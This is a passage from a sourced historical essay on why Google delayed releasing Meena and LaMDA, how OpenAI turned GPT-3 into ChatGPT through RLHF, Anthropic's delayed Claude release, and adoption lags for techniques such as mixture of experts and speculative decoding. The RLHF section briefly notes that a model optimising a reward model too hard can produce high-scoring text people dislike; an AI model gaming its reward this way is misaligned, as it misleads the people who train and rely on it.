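| 2022 | AI Test Kitchen, a constrained trial of LaMDA | Google went ahead |

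Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users, who mostly asked it for things like the weather or a calendar entry. Assistant would have given LaMDA a large audience without a new product. The experiments seem to have been the closest LaMDA came to deployment in an existing service.

At the conference in May 2021, Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai. The audience could not use the system themselves.

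De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that such chatbots would change how people searched the internet. Shazeer predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Frustrated by the refusals, the two prepared to leave. Pichai asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. The company released its software in 2022.

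AI Test Kitchen appeared at the May 2022 conference, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet*. This complicates Lemoine's account. He may have meant that Google dropped a plan for a wider release and kept the constrained one. But he has an interest in the story, because he says his own findings changed the company's mind.

### What Google said before and just after ChatGPT

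The earliest explanation is from January 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not releasing a research demo because of the challenges of safety and bias, but might make the model itself available "in the coming months" to help other researchers. Their post is good evidence that safety was the stated reason from the start and that Google had not yet firmly decided against release.

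The concern had some basis, but the Meena paper does not measure it. The researchers filtered out potentially offensive messages before training and potentially toxic replies afterwards, but did not report how often either filter failed. The first detailed safety figures came two years later, with the LaMDA paper. In *LaMDA*, a blog post accompanying that paper, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) called the safety measure "very early work" and said the model remained below human levels on safety and factual support. The paper describes LaMDA as a recipe that Google might eventually use to make product-ready versions.

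Google's leaders spoke more openly about reputation at a staff meeting in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Entrepreneur reported that an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, when it had had LaMDA "for a while". Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, answered that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. 9to5Google (2022) reported that Dean also accepted that conversational answers met a real need, but immediately pointed to their problems.

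Dean was defending a decision that many in the audience disliked. Still, concern for reputation isn't an especially flattering reason for a company to give, and he gave it before a polished account had time to develop.

None of these statements mentions a threat to search advertising. That is weak evidence against such a motive, since a company would be unlikely to disclose it in a research blog post or to staff already worried about falling behind.

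### Later accounts and the interests behind them

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, worked on the chatbot until 2020. He told the Wall Street Journal that leadership had rejected Meena's release under the company's AI principles. Pichai announced these seven principles in 2018, after employees protested a military contract. One required AI to be "built and tested for safety". In a later interview with Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade put more weight on public relations and the memory of Tay.

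Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into offensive replies, including support for Adolf Hitler. Some Google employees worried that the same could happen with Meena. Nemade's two explanations are compatible, because the principles may have been the formal grounds for a refusal that executives also wanted for other reasons. Nemade was close to the first decisions but had left the project before the later ones. His product never launched, which may also influence his view that Google would have kept holding it back without pressure from OpenAI.

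Shazeer has given a similar account, saying that large companies weigh what they might lose from a system that can say anything against what they might gain. By then he was running a competing start-up, which stood to benefit if Google seemed timid. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and had no rejected chatbot of his own to defend, has also pointed to the company's reputation and to Tay. Brin's admission that Google was "too scared" to release a chatbot fits all three accounts and deserves some weight because he co-founded the company.

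It was reasonable to fear a repeat of Tay. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users soon reported disturbing conversations, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. The damage seems to have been much smaller than with Tay, perhaps because people had already learned from ChatGPT what to expect.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, was also at Google during this period. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he recalls that about half of the people there were "brutal skeptics" who expected LaMDA never to be safe, to keep inventing facts and to undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search. The even split is clearly an impression. Suleyman left to co-found a rival chatbot company and later ran Microsoft's AI business, so he had reasons to describe Google as slow and himself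 as farsighted. His account is still useful because he says people openly argued about what LaMDA would do to the search business.

The Wall Street Journal's sources support him on this. They said executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Google also worried that websites would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

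Pichai attributes the delay mainly to product quality. In an April 2026 podcast interview, he said the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic at a level", as PPC Land reports, and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher bar for release. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that Pichai thought the system had not had enough RLHF, the training method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Pichai was in charge throughout and has a stronger interest than anyone else cited here in presenting the delay as good judgement.

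The LaMDA paper partly supports Pichai. Its researchers used human ratings to filter and rank replies and to select text for further training, but as of January 2022 they had not used reinforcement learning. Whether LaMDA was too toxic to release depends on which version he saw, since an early one without safety training would have been noticeably worse than the one in the paper. The missing training stage better justifies not launching in a particular month than not launching for two years, because Google decided how much to spend on finishing the product.

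### The disputes over Gebru and Lemoine

Two public controversies also appear in explanations of Google's caution. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her. She had refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and had emailed colleagues to complain about the matter. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

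The other controversy began in June 2022, when Lemoine claimed publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July for breaking its security policies, as Fortune's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says broken Google voice assistant proves that A.I* (2022) reports. In the edited transcript *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine tells the model he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and the model agrees. This is poor evidence of sentience, because a model trained to produce fitting replies will often accept the premise of a question. It does show how convincing LaMDA could be. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned five months before Lemoine's claim that people might attribute a personality to such a system.

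Neither dispute can fully explain why Google held back its chatbots. Google declined to release a demo of Meena in January 2020, almost a year before the conflict with Gebru. That conflict may have made executives more careful, but Pichai still presented LaMDA on stage about six months later. Lemoine made his claims public after the May 2022 conference, and by the time of the conference Google had been refusing requests for about two years. Only the earlier controversy inside the company could have affected plans for the conference, and Lemoine is the source for that.

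### Safety, reputation or advertising

The other explanations are harder to separate because they predict much the same decisions. An offensive answer can both harm a user and embarrass Google. A false answer can mislead the user, damage trust in Search and weaken the advertising business that depends on that trust. Executives who called a chatbot unsafe could have meant any of these harms.

Google's refusal to give outside researchers access to Meena is the most informative of its decisions. A few academics testing the chatbot would not have reduced Google's advertising income, so the replacement effect does not explain the refusal well. Fear of bad publicity does, since researchers would have published the worst replies they found. Concern about safety itself explains it less well, because outside testing is a good way to find faults. Google had also just published a detailed paper on its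 methods, so it probably was not trying to keep them from competitors.

The threat to search is a more plausible reason for withholding a full public release. Shazeer's memo shows that at least one senior engineer had described this threat in writing, although it is unclear who read or believed it. An executive who accepted the whole memo would have had little reason to hold back, since the trillions of dollars Shazeer predicted would more than replace the income from search. An executive would have had reason to hold LaMDA back if they believed that chatbots could draw people away from search but doubted that chatbots would earn as much.

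Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release suggests that a fixed quality standard doesn't fully explain why it had held back its chatbots. In early 2023 the company prepared to release Bard, a chatbot that used technology from LaMDA. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Although the technology had improved by then, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Google also applied lower standards to the launch, which caused unease among its staff.

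Google's release of a chatbot soon after ChatGPT does not show whether it had held back more to protect its reputation or its search advertising, because either motive would then have led to a release. ChatGPT made the public more tolerant of chatbots' mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. It also gave people somewhere else to ask their questions, so holding back no longer protected search.

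These accounts barely mention the cost of running the system, though it would have been a serious obstacle to putting LaMDA into Search. A model with 137 billion parameters needs about 270 billion operations per token, and LaMDA generated several candidate replies for each one it sent, sometimes then running searches and revising. But cost is a poor explanation for refusing a small demonstration, because Google could have limited the number of users.

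Concern about reputation has the broadest support in the public evidence as a reason Google held back its chatbots. Dean gave it as a reason in 2022, several people with different interests have repeated it since, and it fits even the smallest refusals. Fear of losing search income probably added to the caution, but the evidence for that comes mostly from what people recalled after ChatGPT succeeded. Records of Google's internal launch reviews could settle more of the question, particularly if they include the safety scores that reviewers required or an estimate of lost advertising.

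## How OpenAI turned language models into a public product, 2019 to 2022

While Google was turning down requests to release Meena and LaMDA, OpenAI gave outsiders access to a series of language models. It published GPT-2 in stages in 2019, withholding the full model for nine months, and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. In January 2022, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions became OpenAI's standard model, and the company released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year.

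### GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the original. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 117 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. The company hoped to gain time for a discussion of the risks. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could build the same model.

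In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 and watching how people used it before deciding on the next. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. A Cornell University group asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text. The second-largest model scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

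OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. The delay may still have been necessary, since the full model was not public during those months and OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat. But other laboratories had released larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back longer would have achieved little.

OpenAI later criticized its own caution over GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes that caution as part of an older way of thinking, in which the company treated models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It contrasts this with iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, learning from its use and applying the lessons to the next one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history "in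 a concerning way". The 2019 documents partly support him, because staged release was already a form of iterative deployment.

### GPT-3 and the paid interface

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), its first commercial product. A developer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and returned its continuation. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters, so developers could not run the model themselves.

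OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering the model through an API instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for research, most smaller organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Misuse had been the main worry about GPT-2, and a developer cannot withdraw a model once it is published. Safety and income both favoured the API, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered more to OpenAI.

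OpenAI started with a private trial and reviewed each application before it could go live. By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of requests for access and had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, according to OpenAI (2020). It also had a new group, called Applied, to turn research into products for users. Evan, a manager, recalls in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that the group was "brand new" when he joined in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and that he ran its engineering through the launch.

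The API also exposed mistakes in the company's planning. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political propaganda, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's output to prevent long misleading articles, but a later trial showed that the limits had little effect on rule violations. OpenAI had a commercial interest in arguing that release teaches more than laboratory research, but these examples are specific and not very flattering.

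### How RLHF works

GPT-3 continued text, so developers often had to include several worked examples in a prompt to get a useful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) offered a way to make the model follow plain instructions. Researchers had used it since 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played computer games, and later to improve summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

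In the first step, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with GPT-3's original training text.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train another network, called the reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores predict which of two answers, A or B, a person will prefer:

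P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the contractor preferred. The error here is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more. Only the difference between scores matters, and contractors never have to score an answer themselves. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs to learn from.

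The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, a language model that pursues its score too hard can end up writing text that scores well but that people dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step:

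adjusted reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the first-step model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and an answer scores 3, but the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the first-step model was. The penalty is 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5, which leaves a reward of 1.5. An answer that scores 2 but is equally likely under both models has no penalty, so its reward is higher, at 2.

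This training made the model worse on some standard tests, including one for French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

### A small model that people preferred

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks such as summarising a given text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

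These results measure preference more than knowledge. On one test of truthfulness, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The training did not clearly reduce social bias. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group that had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 percent of the computation of the original training. The method could also make a model much cheaper to run, since the small model needs less than a hundredth as much computation per token as GPT-3. A company that judged language models only by their raw versions could therefore have badly overestimated the cost of a usable product.

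OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, about four and a half years after the first experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train it. The research began as a way to keep AI systems under human control and had no commercial purpose, but developers overwhelmingly preferred the new models.

### What users provided

A laboratory can pay people to rate an unreleased model, as Google did with LaMDA, but it has to guess what the public will ask. OpenAI also had to guess at first. Customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions because it did not follow them well, so contractors had to invent some. In January 2021 OpenAI put an early InstructGPT, trained only on example answers, on a web page where customers could experiment. The instructions they typed there became most of the prompts for the later versions. OpenAI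 could not have collected these without releasing a model, since people only began to write such prompts once a model could respond.

The prompts differed from researchers' usual tests. About 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18 percent were the question-answering and classification tasks common in academic collections. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. The test prompts came from the service where people were using the model, but so did InstructGPT's training prompts, which gave it some advantage even though the two sets came from different customers.

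For InstructGPT, customers mainly supplied the questions, while paid contractors wrote and ranked the answers. Press accounts sometimes blur these roles. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*) that OpenAI had used "a crowd of humans" for two years, for example to give a thumbs down to poor answers. Direct feedback from users can also help. Noam Shazeer said that engagement with his new company's chatbots rose by more than 30 percent the first time he used such feedback. However, people may spend longer with a chatbot without getting better answers.

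### The decision to launch ChatGPT

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked its conversational interface and built a similar one for GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. To create new training data, people wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. OpenAI (2022) mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, then used RLHF much as before.

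For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT differed little from those models in raw ability on standard tests, but was easier to use and better at working out what people meant.

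OpenAI had therefore taken most of a year to recognise that its own technology could be a product. Outside developers also had access, but under its 2020 rules OpenAI treated applications that let people generate any text they liked as especially open to misuse. Those rules may have discouraged some developers from building a general chatbot before OpenAI did.

The team considered narrower tools for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for a general assistant. Some colleagues wanted to wait for the more capable GPT-4, which was already in development, or for a more polished product. About 50 friends and relatives tried the prototype, and many hardly seemed interested at the time. Only around a tenth used it every day, though the team later saw this as a sign of lasting appeal.

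Schulman made the final decision about two weeks before the launch, with the support of chief executive Sam Altman. Both thought it important to put AI into people's hands quickly. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reports that the order confused some employees, who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. The Verge, citing The New York Times, reports that other staff feared competitors would release chatbots first. OpenAI's launch announcement gave only one purpose, to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. That purpose fits the company's earlier practice, but OpenAI may also have wanted to beat competitors.

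The team spent much of those two weeks trying to provoke harmful answers, and outside groups did the same. Schulman's main concern was that the model made things up. He told Heaven that in "limited evaluations" it had been a bit more factual and safer than other models, and that this was enough to go ahead. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available.

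### How far the success surprised OpenAI

The Verge reports that most OpenAI employees who answered an internal poll expected ChatGPT to attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Someone suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes a passage about a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may concern different polls. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days and 30 million in two months.

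Events at the time support these recollections, although people often exaggerate their surprise after a success. OpenAI scheduled the launch just before a holiday week, a date that Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said he would not have chosen had he known how big the launch would be. The company's servers failed within hours, and many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

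The team was surprised mostly by how many people used ChatGPT. Schulman had expected it to gain a following, and Liam Fedus, another of its makers, said the private trial had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. But a chatbot OpenAI showed at a Microsoft conference earlier that year had attracted almost no attention. Low expectations probably made the launch easier to approve, since executives thought they were approving a small experiment. If they had foreseen tens of millions of users, they might have wanted more testing.

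### What OpenAI did not have to protect

OpenAI had no search engine or advertising business. A successful chatbot might take some customers from its API, but the API was young and ran on the same models, so the replacement effect was weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google's employees had proposed chat features for Search for years but knew that a single answer leaves less room for advertisements and could make Google liable if it was harmful or plagiarised.

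OpenAI also had less of a reputation to lose. One Google employee told the newspaper that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. Meta's experience that autumn suggests this mattered. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model that summarised scientific research, and withdrew it after three days because people criticised its false and biased summaries. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks later and also invented facts, but it stayed online. However, people also expect more accuracy from a scientific tool like Galactica than from something labelled a "research preview", as ChatGPT was.

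OpenAI also held ChatGPT to a lower standard than Google held LaMDA. OpenAI asked whether ChatGPT was better than its own earlier models, while Pichai has said that Google judged LaMDA using its years of experience measuring search quality.

OpenAI's review for this launch was also short and informal. At Meta, employees had to answer questions about how people might misinterpret a project, and some projects also went to public relations staff and to specialists who checked compliance with a 2011 privacy agreement with the US government. Yet Meta released its chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, so a long review process did not prevent a large company from being first. Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, called BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe". He was defending his employer's technology, but his explanation suggests that reviews can change a product as well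 as delay it.

Timnit Gebru, the former Google ethics researcher, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. OpenAI had more to gain, because it needed income and had few other ways to earn it. Microsoft also helped provide the complementary assets that a small company usually lacks. In May 2020 it announced a supercomputer for OpenAI that would also serve other customers, as TechTalks reported, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers. Even with little reputation to protect, OpenAI could not have launched ChatGPT without that equipment and two years' experience of running models for customers.

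### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic, a young company some of whose founders had led the training of GPT-3, had no search business or famous product to protect either, but it still held back its first chatbot. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

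Google feared embarrassing answers, whereas Anthropic's stated concern was speeding up progress in AI. Anthropic therefore generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it was wary of demonstrating advanced abilities. Even a well-behaved chatbot could prompt competitors to move faster. By this reasoning, releasing one does less harm once another company has shown the public something similar.

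Anthropic gave this explanation more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, when it was starting to offer Claude and had an interest in appearing responsible. The statement contains no test results for the 2022 version, so it is unclear how close that version was to a finished product. Anthropic also did not say whether it could have afforded to serve many users. But the decision clearly put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage, since it gave up the chance to be first and the feedback that early users would have provided.

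The gap between training and release was also not much longer for Claude than for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and reached the public as a chatbot in November, while Claude was trained that spring and was in early deployment by March 2023. The larger difference is that developers could use OpenAI's models through its API in the meantime.

Anthropic and Google both moved towards release after ChatGPT appeared. A company might wait for a competitor to go first either to avoid starting a race or to protect its search income, so the timing alone does not establish its motive.

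## Techniques that waited for use, 2017 to 2026

LaMDA and the first Claude were held back until someone approved their release. Companies can also take years to adopt the techniques inside models, even when the research is public and any of them may try it. Mixture of experts took six or seven years to get from a Google paper into leading language models. Speculative decoding and trained reasoning, which also go back to Google papers, took less than three.

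### Mixture of experts

A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them. Each mixture layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that scores them for each token. The program runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = g₁ × expert 1 + g₂ × expert 2 + g₃ × expert 3 + …

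The gating network sets the weight g, which is zero for every expert the program skips. If the program runs 2 of 64 experts, the layer has the parameters of 64 networks but needs about as much computation as two.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) described in a technical report, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion (5.5 percent) for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, it needs about 74 billion operations per token, whereas a dense model of the same size would need 1.3 trillion. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

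The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made it work for large language models by putting a layer of experts between two recurrent layers. The paper appeared a few months before the transformer paper. On a standard collection of news text, the version that needed the least computation slightly beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the text, with 6 percent of the operations per word. It used about 13 percent of the GPU time, because the hardware ran it roughly half as efficiently.

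GPUs work best when they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, and a mixture of experts breaks these blocks up. If 1,024 tokens each go to 4 of 256 experts, an average expert gets only 16 tokens. The experts also sit on different chips, which must send tokens back and forth. During training, the gating network tended to send tokens to the same few experts, which then learned faster and scored even higher, so Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use.

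*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes work on this method over the next few years as "relatively dormant", because most attention went to the transformer itself. Google researchers put experts into transformers in 2020. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, blamed the slow adoption on complexity, communication between chips and unstable training. They simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought the gating network needed at least two to learn. They also found that training failed with low-precision numbers but succeeded if only the gating network used higher precision. Their model reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while a larger dense model took 131 hours on the same hardware.

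Engineering problems explain the wait until about 2021, but after that the evidence for the technique was mixed. The 2022 review reports that Google's GLaM, a mixture of experts, beat GPT-3 with about half the computation per token. But a Switch model with 1.6 trillion parameters did poorly when researchers fine-tuned it for tasks that needed reasoning. Another study fitted a curve to the results of many models and predicted that experts would stop helping once the dense part of a model reached about 900 billion parameters. In 2022 Google built its largest language model, PaLM, as a dense model. The choice was defensible on this evidence, and no public record shows a manager rejecting a mixture of experts.

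*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a mixture of experts. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was one. DeepSeek's report describes some of the engineering behind its own mixture of experts, V3. The company trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs and wrote software that moved tokens between the GPUs while they were still calculating, so the GPUs rarely had to wait. It also found a gentler way to balance work among the experts, by slightly lowering an expert's score when it is overloaded and raising it when it is underused.

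### Speculative decoding

To generate each token, a chip running a trained language model has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding, which Google researchers described in November 2022, uses the arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during those reads.

A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them in one pass. The large model can process them in parallel, as in training, because the tokens are already there. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, then adds one token from the large model.

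The check compares the two models' probabilities for each token. If the small model gave a token a 50 percent chance and the large model gives it 40 percent, the program keeps the token with a probability of 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent. It always keeps a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small one did. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one did. This produces each possible answer exactly as often as the large model would on its own, so users get the same quality sooner.

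If each drafted token has a chance *a* of passing and the small model drafts *g* tokens, the average number of tokens per check is:

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies. With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives about 3.4 tokens per check. The actual speed-up is smaller because drafting takes time. If the small model needs a twentieth of the large model's time per token, drafting four tokens adds 20 percent to the time for each check, and the speed-up is about 2.8. The formula also assumes that every token is equally easy to guess, but a small model guesses the end of a common phrase correctly much more often than a surname.

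The method saves time but requires more computation. In this example, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times as much work per token. The extra computation is worthwhile when a company's chips would otherwise sit idle, but less so when they are already busy serving many users at once.

Speculative decoding needs no special hardware and no change to the large model, so the main obstacle to its use was a lack of demand. Before ChatGPT, which came out in the same month as the Google paper, few companies had millions of people waiting for a model's responses. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict beyond the next token, and notes that these predictions can serve as drafts. Leading developers were therefore designing models with the technique in mind by December 2024. They may have used it earlier, since a company has little reason to announce a change that doesn't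 affect its models' answers.

### From written steps to trained reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose a ticket costs 18 euros, children pay half, and someone asks what two adults and three children would pay. A model that answers immediately has to do all the arithmetic before its first token. If it first writes that the adults pay 36 and the children 27, it can add those numbers to get 63.

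Google researchers published the method in January 2022, and anyone with access to a capable model could try it the same day. OpenAI didn't release o1, a model trained to reason in this way, until September 2024. In this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at each of many problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Unlike RLHF, this training doesn't require people to rank the answers.

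The prompting method showed that writing out steps helped, but it did not teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning could do that only if the model already solved some of the problems. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the computing time goes to attempts that teach it nothing. Reasoning also makes answers expensive, since a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates 26 times as much text as one that writes only the answer. A company needed customers who would pay more and wait longer.

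Others quickly followed OpenAI's release of o1. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the review *LLMs4All* (2025) rates its reasoning as on par with o1's. DeepSeek's December 2024 report describes using a model from the R1 series to help train V3, so the company had a working version about three months after o1 appeared, though it may have started work before o1's release. This suggests that the hard part was finding out which kind of training worked, and that a strong team could then copy it fairly quickly.

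A bigger network may not have been necessary either. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. This is an outside analyst's account, but if it is right, 18 months of improvement came from further training alone. The public dates don't show how long OpenAI had a working version of o1 before releasing it, so part of the lag could have come from a management decision.

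### How the lags compare

| Technique | First publication | Regular use in leading models | Lag | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | March 2023 if the GPT-4 rumour is right, otherwise February 2024 | 6 to 7 years | Hardware and engineering, then doubts about the benefit at large scale |
| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | By about December 2024 | About 2 years or less | Little demand before chatbots |
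| Chain of thought, as trained reasoning | January 2022 | September 2024 | 2 years 8 months | No proven training method, and base models that were too weak |

The length of each lag depends partly on the starting date chosen. Mixture of experts waited more than 30 years if we count from 1991, but for most of that time nobody had a network large enough to need it. All of these lags can be explained without assuming that anyone decided to hold a technique back. Managers did decide how many engineers and chips each idea received, but the public record contains almost nothing about those choices.

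All three techniques came from Google, which was typical of the period. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, listed 26 innovations from companies and checked which appeared in the ten largest publicly documented language models.

| Company | Innovations | Times adopted in the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
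| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Each Google innovation was used in about four of the ten models, about the same as for OpenAI's and Meta's. Google's lead therefore came from the number of its innovations, many of which other companies used. This fits Teece's argument that the inventor of an enabling technique keeps only a small part of its value. But four of the ten models came from Google or its sister company DeepMind, so rivals did not account for all of this use. Cottier and colleagues warn that the choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary, and they had to leave out GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed how it worked.

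### The Chinchilla correction

One of the most valuable improvements of these years was a better way to divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate.

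| If the budget grows 100-fold | Parameters grow by | Training text grows by |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann's advice | 10 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann's team demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. The team also fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, with N parameters and D tokens of text:

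loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

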